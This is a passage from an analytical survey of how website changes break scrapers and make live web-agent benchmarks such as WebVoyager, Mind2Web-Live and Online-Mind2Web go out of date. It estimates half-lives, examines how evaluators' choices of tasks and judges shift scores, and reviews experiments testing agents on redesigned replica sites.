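Verification finds wrappers only after they have broken. In *Robust Web Extraction* (2009), Dalvi, Bohannon and Sha tried to predict which extraction rules would break so that operators could choose more durable ones at the start.

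Researchers have modeled each new version of a page as the result of random edits to the old one. An edit can delete an element from the DOM, insert one or change an element's type. Their program learned how likely each kind of edit is by comparing archived versions of the same pages. For example, sites might often insert `div` blocks but rarely delete tables. The resulting model gives a probability for every possible next version of a page. A scraping rule's chance of surviving a site change is the total probability of the versions in which it still finds the right element.

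Parameswaran and colleagues give two rules that extract the number of votes for a film on IMDb, the film database:

- `/html/body/div[2]/table/td[2]/text()`
- `//table[@width='80%']/td[2]/text()`

This simplified calculation uses invented probabilities. Suppose that the next version has a 10% chance of a new block above the table, a 5% chance of an extra element around the table and a 5% chance of reordered cells. If these edits are independent, the first rule survives with probability 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81. The second rule doesn't depend on anything outside the table, but it breaks if the cells are reordered or the table's width changes. If a width change has an independent 3% chance, the second rule survives with probability 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.92, so the operator should use it.

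Parameswaran and colleagues later tested rules chosen in this way on every Internet Archive copy of about ten IMDb pages. From one version to the next, the full path from the top of the page lost its target about 15% of the time, while the rule chosen by the model lost it about 5% of the time. Their own method, which compares the whole old page with the whole new one, failed less than 1% of the time. It also gives each extraction a confidence score, so an operator can send the doubtful ones to a person.

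We can't convert these percentages into half-lives because they are based on the number of archived versions, not days. They also depend on the assumption that the target never disappears from the page, which is reasonable for a vote count on IMDb but less so for a filter on a booking site.

### Estimating how often a page changes

Search engines have to decide how often to revisit each page, so their engineers have developed ways to estimate how often it changes. They usually start with a Poisson process, which Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina used for web pages. This model assumes that changes occur independently at a constant average rate λ, so the chance that a page stays the same for a time t is e^(−λt). This is also the survival formula for a constant hazard rate, although a page can change many times after the first change, while a broken script fails only once.

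The simplest estimate of λ is the number of changes detected divided by the time observed. This estimate is too low because a crawler that visits once a month counts several changes between visits as one. If a page changes once a month on average, the chance that a monthly check finds a difference is 1 − e^(−1) = 0.63, so the estimate will settle near 0.63 changes a month, however long the crawler runs.

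The checks that find no change allow a better estimate. Suppose that u of n checks find the page unchanged. Then u/n estimates e^(−λ), with λ measured per interval between checks, so λ is approximately −ln(u/n). This becomes infinite if every check finds a change. Cho and Garcia-Molina avoid the problem by adding 0.5 to both numbers, in a formula that Grimes and O'Brien (2008), in *Microscale Evolution of Web Pages*, also use:

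rate per interval = −ln((u + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Suppose a tester checks a booking form once a month for a year and finds changes in 4 of the 12 checks. The tester found no change in the other 8, so the corrected estimate is −ln(8.5 / 12.5) = 0.39 changes a month. The simple count gives 4 / 12 = 0.33. The correction grows when changes are frequent. If the tester had found a change in all 12 checks, the simple count would give 1 a month and the corrected formula would give 3.2.

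With so few checks, though, chance affects the estimate more than the correction does. For four changes in 12 checks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.05 changes a month. More checks narrow this range, and more frequent checks also miss fewer changes. Neither formula counts a change that the site reverses between two checks, as it might after a short trial of a new design.

Grimes and O'Brien, who worked at Google, checked about 23,000 fast-changing pages every hour and found that relatively few strictly fitted the Poisson model, although only a small share differed from it significantly. Many pages changed exactly 24 hours after their last change, and there were fewer changes at night and at weekends. Avrachenkov, Patil and Thoppe (2020), in *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages*, have since developed change-rate estimators that a crawler can update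 as it runs.

### Which changes matter to a task

Measured rates of change depend heavily on what researchers count as a change. Cho and Garcia-Molina downloaded 720,000 pages every day for four months and compared checksums, short codes that change if even one character on the page does. This method counts a new advert or visitor counter as a change, just as it does a redesigned checkout. *A Large-Scale Study of the Evolution of Web Pages* reports that 40% of the pages they downloaded changed within a week, and 23% of those on .com addresses changed every day.

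Grimes and O'Brien ignored small differences by using a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the content changes slightly, and counting a change only when at least six bits of the fingerprint differed. Even so, they estimated that more than half of their pages changed more often than once every four hours. But they had chosen pages that change quickly, and most of these updates were probably new content in an unchanged layout.

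Structure changes much more slowly. Dontcheva, Drucker and colleagues (2007), in *Changes in Webpage Structure over Time*, followed about 12,000 pages from 20 sites for five months. Page structure hardly changed on quieter sites, and most changes on busy sites were minor. Some busy sites changed drastically, but only about once every couple of months.

All of these crawls are from 2008 or earlier, when far fewer sites built their pages with scripts in the browser, so the exact rates may no longer apply. But the XPath failures that Kluge and Stocco measured suggest page structure still changes often enough to matter.

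A page's content and structure can also change independently. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from live pages, compares a Digital Public Library of America page from January 2018 with the same page in November 2025. The titles, images and links are identical, but the layout and the DOM are different. Its other example, a recipe page on TheMealDB, shows the same pattern over eight years. A program that monitored only the titles would have reported no change, even though a wrapper that relied on their position could have broken. The reverse is common on hotel sites, where prices change constantly while the booking form stays the same.

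For a web agent, the useful figure is the rate of changes that make it fail. If each change has the same independent chance of doing so, then:

failure rate = rate of change × share of changes that cause failure

The booking form changes 0.39 times a month. If one change in ten makes the agent fail, the hazard rate is 0.039 a month and the half-life is about 18 months. If half do, it is under four months. A crawl can't measure the share of changes that cause failure, because it depends on the task and the agent. But a tester can ignore changes that are very unlikely to matter by monitoring only the parts of the page that the task uses, such as the date boxes, the free-cancellation filter and the button that leads to payment.

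### Scrapers that language models maintain

Language models can now write and repair scrapers, so a broken scraper takes much less human work to fix. For *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 320 questions whose answers keep changing, such as what is on tomorrow at China's National Centre for the Performing Arts. Each question comes with a small scraper that fetches the correct answer at the moment of the test. Claude 4.5 wrote the scrapers, and people checked them. The researchers estimate that this cut the human work per scraper from about four hours to three minutes. They also report how often the scrapers needed repair.

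During the evaluation, which ran from 10 to 15 January 2026, about 5% of the scrapers needed repair because a site had changed. A repair program built on a language model fixed all of them. If the 5% broke at a constant rate over those six days, then:

h = −ln(0.95) / 6 = 0.0085 per day

half-life = 0.693 / 0.0085 = 81 days

That is about 2.7 months, close to the 2.45 months for the test scripts, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Some scrapers could have broken between their last check and 10 January, in which case the true half-life is longer. The 320 questions also share scrapers because the researchers made the harder questions by rewording easier ones. One change to a site could therefore have broken several questions at once.

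The count may also have missed some failures, because the repair program starts only when a scraper crashes, returns nothing or gives an obviously invalid answer. Zhou and colleagues banned code that hides errors, so more failures cause a crash. But a scraper that reads the city tax as the room price doesn't crash, and its answer looks valid.

Najafi, Uluturk and Varol (2026) check repairs more thoroughly in *Social-Annotate*. Their browser extension adds survey questions to social media posts, and when a selector goes out of date, the questions don't appear. To repair it, a language model proposes new selectors, and the program tries them in a real browser. It submits a test survey and checks that the saved record contains the right post, time and engagement figures. A person then has to approve the change. The method worked on all five archived versions of X (formerly Twitter) that the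 researchers tried. This suggests that a model can repair selectors after a redesign, but the researchers didn't measure how long each set of selectors would have lasted.

Benchmark designers have begun to rely on wrappers too. *WebLists* (Bohra, Saroyan and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 200 tasks that involve extracting lists, such as job openings, from 50 company websites. Just before each test, a script written for that site collects the current list, which serves as the correct answer. Bohra and colleagues say this gives them metrics that "do not deteriorate over time", which is true only while somebody maintains the scripts. If a script starts reading the wrong list after a redesign, an agent that extracts the right one will get a low score.

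## How quickly do live web benchmarks go out of date?

Live benchmarks need upkeep because their tasks expire. In the clearest count so far, about one task in eight had expired after a year. Most evaluators have responded by editing or deleting tasks, each in their own way, so two scores on the same benchmark often come from different versions of it.

### One task in eight within a year

Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *WebCanvas*, took 780 tasks from Mind2Web about a year after its release and tried to carry them out on the live sites. They found that 96 no longer applied because the sites had changed their content or the way they worked. If tasks expire at a constant rate, then:

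h = −ln(1 − 96/780) / 1 = 0.131 per year

half-life = 0.693 / 0.131 = 5.3 years

That half-life overestimates how long an ordinary task list would last, because the researchers had already excluded every task that mentioned a particular date or time. About 12% of WebVoyager tasks have fixed dates. If a list had that share of dated tasks and all of them expired within the year, 77% of the list would survive and the half-life would fall to 2.7 years.

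Pan and colleagues also dropped 142 tasks that were ambiguous or hard to check. The remaining 542 became a live benchmark called Mind2Web-Live. To grade a run, they marked "key nodes", steps that every route to the goal must include. For a task about upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, these include reaching the page of coming releases and applying the adventure filter. They identified key nodes by page address where they could, because element paths break when a layout changes. Addresses change too, so Xue and colleagues consider the method unreliable. If a site renames its addresses, the automatic check can fail every agent that completes the task.

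Over the next three months, Pan and colleagues replayed the recorded solutions and found that 18 of the 542 tasks needed repair. As a yearly rate, this is:

h = −ln(1 − 18/542) / 0.25 = 0.135 per year

share needing repair in a year = 1 − e^(−0.135) = 12.6%

This is almost the same as the 12.3% that expired in the first year, but it includes tasks that had not expired. Seven of the 18 tasks had expired. In the other 11, the recorded route had changed but a person could still reach the goal. Counting only expired tasks, the rate was about 5% a year, which gives a half-life of 13 years. With only seven cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. The expiry rate may also be lower than in the first year because the researchers had just removed the tasks that no longer worked, and those that remained were probably less likely to expire.

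### What evaluators did with WebVoyager's 643 tasks

WebVoyager came out in January 2024, and its creators have not kept it up to date. For *Emergence WebVoyager*, two people audited all 643 WebVoyager tasks and found more than 75 with fixed dates. Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents* gives the example of finding the best-reviewed hotel in Chennai with free cancellation for the night of 20 December 2023. Tasks without dates have expired too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) mentions one about finding the price of a purple iPhone 14 Plus with 256GB of storage, which was no longer available.

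Each evaluator decided separately what to do about such tasks. According to the audit, Browser Use, a company that makes an open-source agent, removed 55 tasks as impossible. Two other agent developers removed fewer: Skyvern removed eight and Convergence removed three. Google and OpenAI also removed some tasks when testing their agents, Project Mariner and Operator, but did not state how many.

Some evaluators also changed the wording of tasks. One task asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating, and Skyvern changed this to at least 4.5 stars. Perfect ratings are rare, so the original task could require searching through several pages. The auditors concluded that many of the 55 tasks that Browser Use called impossible were merely difficult.

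Even moving a date forward can change a task's difficulty. On a site with a pop-up calendar, an agent may have to click once for every month between today and the booking. For Agent-E, another web agent, the developers added eight months to the original dates, but many evaluators did not explain how they handled the dates.

The number of tasks evaluators remove from WebVoyager mostly reflects how strict they are, so it can't give us a half-life for the benchmark. If it measured expiry, it should grow as the benchmark ages, but it hasn't grown steadily. Browser Use removed 55 tasks in late 2024, and Google DeepMind removed 84 in October 2025, even after moving dates forward. In August 2026, Alibaba Cloud reported a score on the full 643-task benchmark.

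### How removing tasks raises a score

Browser Use reported a success rate of 89% on the 588 tasks that the audit says it kept. That is about 523 successes. If the 55 removed tasks count as failures, the score becomes:

523 / 643 = 81%

If the agent had passed all 55 removed tasks, its score on the full list would have been 90%. Its score on the possible tasks depends on how many of those 55 were really impossible. If only eight were, the number Skyvern removed, and the agent would have failed the other 47, that score would be 523 / 635, or 82%.

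It is right to remove expired tasks, since we learn nothing about an agent when it fails one. But an evaluator who runs the agent first and then looks for impossible tasks among its failures will tend to remove hard tasks too.

Browser Use's grading also favoured a higher score. A program labelled each run as a success, a failure or unknown, and people then reviewed only the failures and unknowns, so they could not catch runs wrongly marked as successes. The size of the task list is also uncertain, because Zunic, a co-founder of the company, gives it as 586 tasks, two fewer than in the audit.

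### Why Operator's two scores don't show decay

In January 2025 OpenAI reported that Operator had completed 87% of WebVoyager tasks. *Emergence WebVoyager* later reported a rate of 68.6%. Website changes alone can't explain the 18-point difference, because almost everything else about the test had changed too.

The auditors had rebuilt the benchmark, replacing tasks that hardly needed a web agent with harder ones, for a total of 535. They judged that about 15% of the original tasks were too easy in this way. One asked for the men's 100-metre world record, which a model may know from its training. The new tasks alone could have lowered scores substantially. If an agent passed every easy task but only 60% of their replacements, its score would fall by six percentage points (0.15 × 0.40).

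The rules were also stricter. The original benchmark starts an agent on a particular site but lets it go elsewhere if it gets stuck. In the new version, each task names a site, and an agent that finds the answer somewhere else fails. Two people judged every run against written criteria and agreed 95.9% of the time. OpenAI did not say how it judged its runs or which tasks it removed.

The agent may have changed too, since OpenAI later moved Operator to a newer model, o3. The time between the tests may also have been short. An example task in the audit uses dates in May 2025, set 20 days ahead, which suggests that the auditors were preparing tests only about three months after OpenAI's report. Emergence AI, which ran the audit, also makes Agent-E, a competitor to Operator. That is a reason to want an outside group to repeat the audit, though it doesn't invalidate the result.

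Operator completed all of its tasks on Apple's site but only 35% on Booking.com, so the mix of sites can change its overall score by several points. If an evaluator replaced a tenth of the tasks, swapping ones as hard for Operator as Booking.com's for ones as easy as Apple's, the score would rise by 6.5 points.

An average can also hide a large drop on one site. Each of the 14 named sites has 35 of the 535 tasks. If Apple redesigned its pages and Operator's success there fell from 100% to 35%, Operator's overall score would drop by only about four points. A customer who used the agent to shop at Apple would see it fail about two times in three.

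### Where the scores stood in late 2026

WebVoyager scores are now close to the maximum. The table lists several reports that give enough detail to recalculate their scores. The browser-control and Wuying results were reported by their developers and come from leaderboards compiled by Steel.dev, a company that runs browsers for agents. The TinyFish result comes from a comparison that TinyFish commissioned, which Le describes in *#1 on WebVoyager*. In the last column, removed tasks count as failures.

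| System | Tasks | Judge | Reported score | Score out of 643 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use, December 2024 | 586 | Model, with people rechecking failures | 89.1% | 81% |
| RMSWeb 32B, mid-2026 | 588 | GPT-4o | 87.6% | 80% |
| browser-control with Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 615 | GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 95% |
| Wuying-Browser-Agent-27B, August 2026 | 643 | Model | 80.6% | 81% |
| TinyFish, undated | 641 | Model | 91.1% | 91% |

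RMSWeb, the agent that Liu and colleagues trained, appears to beat Alibaba Cloud's Wuying by seven points, but this lead disappears if the removed tasks count as failures. That doesn't prove the two are equally good, because some of the removed tasks really had expired and the judges differed.

The browser-control agent passed 610 of the 643 WebVoyager tasks, so at most 33 (5%) can have been impossible in June 2026, unless the judge was too generous. Some tasks had presumably been edited by then. That 5% is less than half the share of Mind2Web tasks that expired in one year, even though WebVoyager was more than two years old. WebVoyager uses just 15 sites, most of them large and well established, which may explain part of the difference.

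Reported scores for the same model also vary. Liu and colleagues cite another team's score of 88.6% for Google's Gemini computer-use preview on a 595-task version of WebVoyager. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 79.9% for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use on Browserbase's test system. Google DeepMind warns that developers' own WebVoyager results are hard to compare because developers run the tests at different times and exclude different tasks.

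An agent that scores near 100% on one web benchmark can still fail tasks on another. In June 2026, Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5, the model behind the 99.2% result, passed 80% of a different set of 100 tasks on live sites. The two tests used different software to control the browser, so task difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

On Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues' 300-task benchmark, the choice of judge affects scores more than the choice of tasks. Google DeepMind reported 69.0% in October 2025, using the majority verdict of three human judges on each run. Liu and colleagues reported 68.1% for their larger model in mid-2026, using GPT-4o as the judge. Xue and colleagues had found that GPT-4o gave all six agents they tested higher scores than people did, by 7.8 points on average, so human judges would probably have given Liu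 and colleagues' model a lower score.

The highest scores come from developers who chose their own judges. Steel.dev lists 97.0% for Browser Use's cloud agent, scored by a judge the company built, and 93.0% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI reported without releasing the individual runs. The best score on Princeton University's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard is much lower, at 42.3%, from an agent using GPT-5. Princeton has stopped adding new models, so this score is weak evidence of how well agents perform in late 2026.

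Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. Yutori, another agent developer, scored several agents with both human judges and WebJudge, the automatic method that Xue and colleagues designed. Claude 4.0 scored higher than Claude 4.5 with the human judges (61.0% to 55.0%) but lower with WebJudge (47.7% to 59.3%).

The OSU NLP Group, which runs the benchmark's official leaderboard, tells submitters to use o4-mini as the judge. OpenAI is withdrawing that model, so new automatic scores will not be strictly comparable with the old ones.

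If the 300 tasks expired at the same rate as the Mind2Web tasks, about 14% of them, or roughly 40, would have expired between April 2025 and June 2026. But a score of 97.0% allows for at most nine impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators promised to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty, which could explain the difference. The original tasks may also have been less likely to expire than average, or Browser Use's judge may have passed some runs that should have failed.

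### Why scores rise while sites change

Improvements in agents can hide the effect of expired tasks. Suppose an agent completes 61% of a benchmark when every task is possible. A year later, 12% of the tasks have expired, but a new version of the agent completes 80% of the rest. Its score rises to 70% (0.88 × 0.80), and a reader couldn't tell from that score that any tasks had expired.

Searching Google can also raise an agent's score without making it more reliable on the site itself. The simple program that searches Google and opens one result solved 51% of a WebVoyager sample but only 22% of an Online-Mind2Web sample, where it passed about half of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones. An agent that takes this shortcut doesn't use the site's own menus and filters, so a redesign may not affect its score. The OSU NLP Group now asks evaluators to start each task on the named site, not on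 Google.

Answers can also leak when developers publish their runs for others to check. Steel.dev notes that two groups released all 300 of their Online-Mind2Web runs. A later model could train on those runs, or an agent could find them through a search. The OSU NLP Group asks developers not to train on the benchmark, and Princeton encrypts the runs it shares.

Site drift reduces this advantage when the leaked answer is a price or room rate, which soon goes out of date. Knowing the route to the answer stays useful for longer, as does knowing an answer that never changes, such as a film's release date. None of the scores above comes with a measurement of how much leakage contributed to it.

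Repeated attempts also raise scores. H Company's Surfer-H scored 92.2% on WebVoyager using a second model that checked its answers and sent it back to try again, up to ten times. Comparing that score with an older one from a single attempt would hide any drop in performance caused by site changes, because an agent with ten attempts has more chances to recover from a confusing page.

### When sites stop letting agents in

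Scores can fall when sites restrict access, even if every page stays the same. WebVoyager tried to use sites without CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs. By the time of the Emergence audit, Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary had begun to occasionally show CAPTCHAs or refuse access. Xue and colleagues left out strongly protected sites when they built Online-Mind2Web in 2025.

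How much such blocks lower a score depends on the test's rules. The Agent-E evaluation counted a CAPTCHA as a failure. The Emergence rules allow a person to step in when a CAPTCHA appears on a site that the task needs, and they allow another attempt after a temporary outage. As sites tighten their protection, scores will fall under the Agent-E rule but may not change under the Emergence rules. The Emergence rules give a better measure of the agent's skill, but the Agent-E rule is closer to what users experience if they leave an agent to work alone.

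An agent's score also depends on where it is run. Pan and colleagues ran the same GPT-3.5 agent on Mind2Web-Live from three countries. It completed 16.5% of the tasks from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.7% from the United Kingdom. The US figure had a standard deviation of two percentage points over three runs, so the UK result is too low to be explained by ordinary variation. The researchers didn't separate blocked pages from pages that only looked different.

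The same task can be harder in another country because websites change with the visitor's location. The auditors found that ESPN may leave ice hockey off its home page, that Amazon changes its language, and that sites in the European Union may have to show a cookie notice first. Most of the WebVoyager evaluations in the audit did not state where the agent ran. If a tester moved an agent to a server in another country between two tests, a resulting drop in its score could look just like decay.

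Site owners' policies, such as Cloudflare's default block on AI crawlers, have also become a source of drift. Chen, Chen and Karray found that by October 2026, 21% of popular sites refused OpenAI's page fetcher by name. They measured this only once, so the figure doesn't show how fast such refusals were spreading. Ishmam and Marino expect anti-bot measures to become stricter, as do the Emergence auditors. If they are right, past rates of task expiry will underestimate how many tasks agents lose in future, because a person can still do a blocked task, so it doesn't count as expired.

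### Tasks last longer than scripts

Test scripts go out of date much faster than the tasks they carry out. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that 81.7% of their repaired scripts broke again within about six months. Their scripts came from Mind2Web, as did the tasks checked by Pan and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues. The table converts these studies' results to half-lives, assuming constant rates.

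| What had to survive | Failures | Rough half-life |
|---|---|---|
| A Selenium script with fixed locators | 98 of 120 in six months | 2.45 months |
| The task and its recorded route, dated tasks apparently included | 47% of 650 in about 21 months | 1.9 years |
| The task and its recorded route, dated tasks excluded | 18 of 542 in three months | 5.1 years |
| The task alone, dated tasks excluded | 96 of 780 in a year | 5.3 years |

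The 21 months is an estimate, based on recordings made in mid-2023 and a paper that appeared in April 2025.

The 5.1 years is surprisingly long for recorded routes. If those routes had broken as fast as the Selenium scripts, more than half would have failed in three months. Pan and colleagues found only 11 changed routes among the 535 tasks that were still possible. Their replay software matched each element on the new page by its stored path, value and position, so it could probably handle many small changes that would stop a Selenium script. Zhang and colleagues had also tested only the longest script for each site.

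A recorded route therefore breaks within months if it depends on the exact code of each page. The same sequence of pages and buttons can last much longer if the software or person following it is flexible about how to find each button. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for personalised web agents, maintains its tasks by first replaying each recorded route. If fewer than three replays reach the final page, a capable model attempts the task, because a changed interface doesn't necessarily make the task impossible.

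This is encouraging for web agents that read each page afresh, because the goal is usually still reachable after a year. The figure for agents is therefore probably longer than the 2.45 months for scripts. It is probably shorter than the 5.3 years for tasks, because an agent can fail on a task that is still possible, and this range is too wide to help testers much with planning.

Narrowing this estimate would require testing an unchanged agent on the same tasks at two or more dates, and none of the WebVoyager or Online-Mind2Web scores above comes from such a test. Such tests are rare because sites change slowly and, as Ishmam and Marino point out, the data behind the tasks can change between tests.

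*WebCanvas* comes closest to a before-and-after test with its results for MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's saved pages from 2023. On 40 tasks with saved pages, MindAct predicted 44.3% of single steps correctly, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4. On the live sites a year later, MindAct reached 25.5% of the key nodes, while GPT-4 reached 41.1%. MindAct may have fallen behind because it had learned page designs that no longer existed. But the test on saved pages gave credit only for following the recorded route, which MindAct had been trained to do, so it might have scored below GPT-4 on the live sites even in 2023.

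## How much success does an agent lose when only the interface changes?

How much success an agent loses depends mainly on how it reads the page and which page designs it has learned from. In the most direct experiment so far, a small model's success rate varied by 7 to 8 percentage points across six versions of the same websites when it read the pages as text, and by 18.8 points when it used marked screenshots. People did equally well on every version.

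### Why a live site can't settle the question

A live site's interface, content and access rules can all change between two tests, as in the hotel example, so a drop in the agent's score doesn't measure the effect of a redesign. On a replica, the owner can change only the interface, so any difference in score between two versions must come from the interface or from chance.

Ishmam and Marino rebuilt the old designs as working sites instead of using the Internet Archive's copies. The Archive stores only saved pages, so an agent that types a search nobody archived gets an error. It also limits how fast visitors can request pages.

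### Three sites in six versions

Their benchmark has an encyclopedia that uses articles from Simple English Wikipedia, a news site that uses articles from Wikinews, and a shop with about 1.18 million products from Amazon. Each site has a single store of content and six front ends, which are the pages and controls that a visitor sees. The first five imitate designs from different eras:

| Version | Wiki | News | Shop |
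|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2001 | 2000s | 2000 |
| 2 | 2002 | 2004 | 2005 |
| 3 | 2003–04 | 2008 | 2010 |
| 4 | 2005–22 | 2016 | 2015 |
| 5 | 2023–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
| 6 | Plain theme | Plain theme | Plain theme |

Version 6 doesn't belong to any era and serves as a comparison. The researchers based the other versions on archived pages and wrote code typical of each period, partly using coding agents. They couldn't find archived Wikipedia article pages from 2001, so they extended the home page's design. They describe these versions as close replicas, not exact copies.

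The versions differ in how they work as well as how they look. In the 2001 encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and effectively requires an exact title, and long articles have no table of contents. Later versions suggest titles as the visitor types. The newest news site hides its search box behind an icon, and the newest shop shows pop-up adverts. The shop's first three versions put product details on separate pages, and the next two put them in tabs on the same page.

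The amount of change also varies by site. Across the five historical versions of the shop, the average number of links, buttons and fields on a page ranges from 20.7 to 34.7. The researchers report a wider, eightfold range because they include the plain theme, which averages 4.4. The encyclopedia hardly changes by comparison, and its accessibility tree is only 13% longer in the newest version than in the oldest.

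There are 231 goals, such as finding the colour of a camera adapter or following a chain of links between articles. Each goal exists on all six versions, which makes 1,386 tasks. The researchers set aside 128 goals for training and tested agents on the other 103. They ran each test three times, so each agent's percentage on a version is based on 309 attempts. A program compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer for 229 of the 231 goals, and a language model judges the other two.

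### Text readers and screenshot readers

The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of people and two small open models without special training. A marked screenshot has a numbered label on each element the agent can use.

| Who, and what they saw | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, page code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 | 7.4 |
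| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, marked screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, plain screenshot | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B, accessibility tree | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 21.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B, marked screenshot | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 | 7.4 |

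The human score was the same on every version partly because of how it was measured. Participants first tried every task on one randomly chosen version. They then repeated the tasks they had failed, and the harder tasks they had passed, on all six versions. An easier task passed on the first try counted as a success on every version. Still, the harder tasks showed no difference between versions, and they were the most likely to show one.

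Chance could explain much of the variation with text input. If the Qwen model had a 23% chance of success on every attempt, the standard error for 309 attempts would be 2.4 points, and the best and worst of six equally hard versions would differ by about six points on average. The observed ranges of 7.4 and 8.1 points are only slightly larger. The real noise is probably somewhat smaller, because some goals are reliably easy and others reliably hard.

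Chance can't explain the variation in results with marked screenshots, where the same calculation gives an expected range of less than five points. The model was the same in each test, so the extra variation comes from what it saw. Ishmam and Marino suggest that a site's appearance has changed much more over the years than its code. In the 2001 encyclopedia, for example, several models never found the search box.

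The evidence against screenshots is weaker for other models. Gemma's score varied by 7.4 points with marked screenshots, hardly more than with text, though its worst score was still only half its best. The tasks also favour agents that read text, because about three quarters of the goals need no visual information.

A small range of scores can be misleading. Given plain screenshots, the Qwen model varied by only one point across versions because it almost never succeeded on any of them. A score of 1% can barely fall, so we can't use this result to judge how well the model copes with a redesign.

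### The step from version 4 to version 5

Most of the changes in this experiment are far larger than any that will occur during a year of live testing. The step from version 4 to version 5 is the most relevant because it replaces designs from the 2010s with those of today. Five of the untrained models solved more than a few tasks from text, both with page code and with the accessibility tree. Their ten scores, one for each model and input type, all fell between these two versions, by 0.9 to 8.1 points. If the two versions were equally hard, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times.

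The losses ranged from 7% to 30% of the version 4 score, with a median of about 18%. That is modest for roughly a decade of redesign on the shop and news sites. It averages about 2% a year, but a site's users get the whole loss on the day the new design goes live.

A small change in the average could also hide many changes in individual results. To check, Ishmam and Marino counted the goals that an agent solved on at least one version and failed on at least one other. For an untrained Qwen-3 4B reading the accessibility tree, this flip rate was 75%. They interpreted each flip as a failure caused by the version, since the agent had solved the same goal on another version.

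That reading is too generous to the measure. Qwen-3 4B succeeded on 20.4% of attempts overall. Suppose that it had exactly this chance on every goal and every version, so that the interface made no difference at all. With one attempt per version, the share of goals with mixed results would be:

1 − 0.796⁶ − 0.204⁶ = 0.75

Real goals differ in difficulty, which would lower this figure, while counting several runs per version could raise it. A tester can't use the flip rate alone to separate the effect of a redesign from an agent's ordinary inconsistency. The tester would also need to know how often results flip when the agent repeats a goal on the same version.

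### Agents that train on one version

Training can make an agent much more sensitive to the interface. Ishmam and Marino had GPT-5 complete the training tasks, then trained smaller models to imitate its successful runs, including its written plans and notes. They compared training on one version with training on several. These are the success rates for Qwen-3 4B, in per cent:

| Training | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
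|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

After training on version 1, the model's score fell steadily as the designs became more modern, from 23.0% on version 1 to 9.7% on version 5. The untrained model lost only 3.2 points between the same two versions, which suggests version 5 is a little harder. Training on a single design caused the remaining drop of about ten points, and it raised the model's score on version 1 by just one point.

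Likewise, training on version 5 cut the score on version 1 from 22.0% to 13.6%. A developer who trains an agent on today's sites could therefore make it worse on future versions, even if it seems slightly better at first. This makes it more plausible that MindAct, the model Pan and colleagues tested, fell behind GPT-4 on live sites because it had learned page designs that no longer existed.

Success seems to depend on how much a new design differs from the old one, but the pattern is less regular in other models. Llama-3.1 8B, trained on version 1, scored 18.1% on that version, 17.8% on version 4 and 7.1% on version 5. The "thinking" variant of Qwen-3 4B, which reasons at length before it acts, did badly on every version the researchers tested after it was trained on only one. Even on version 1, which it had trained on, its score fell from 29.1% to 14.6%.

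Training on five versions worked much better. Qwen-3 4B scored 29.7% on version 6, which it had never seen, up from 23.0% without training. Llama rose from 0.8% to 26.2%. The thinking model was again an exception, falling from 29.5% to 27.9%.

But the models trained on five versions also had more data, about 640 recorded runs instead of 128. A fair comparison would use 640 runs from one version and 640 from five. The researchers found that extra data from one version stopped helping while extra data from all six kept helping, but those two groups of models also learned from different parts of the recorded runs.

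They offer a mathematical reason to expect variety to matter. Suppose an agent trains on k versions with M examples from each, and that the versions are random draws from all the designs a site might have. With high probability, the gap between its training error and its expected error on a new version is at most:

C/√(kM) + C/√k

C is a constant that depends on the model. More examples per version shrink only the first term, so with one version the second term stays at C regardless of the amount of data. With five versions, the second term falls by 55%. This supports the general idea but can't predict a score, because C is enormous for a real model and the error measures imitation rather than task completion. Real redesigns also aren't random draws, since each one usually starts from the last.

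Retraining after every redesign is also only a partial solution. When Ishmam and Marino trained models on version 6 and then on version 1, the scores on version 6 fell. An agent that works on many sites could get worse at old designs that other sites still use.

### Would a stronger agent lose as much?

The models in these tests are far weaker than the agents people use in late 2026. A stronger one might recover from a missing search box by scrolling or trying the menu. GPT-5 completed 757 of the 768 training tasks across all six versions. Even if all 11 failures had been on one version, its score there would have been 91.4%. But GPT-5 had the expected answer and a plan that a person had refined, so it could in principle have passed without finding anything. On a small set of tasks with unrefined plans, it completed 60% to 70%.

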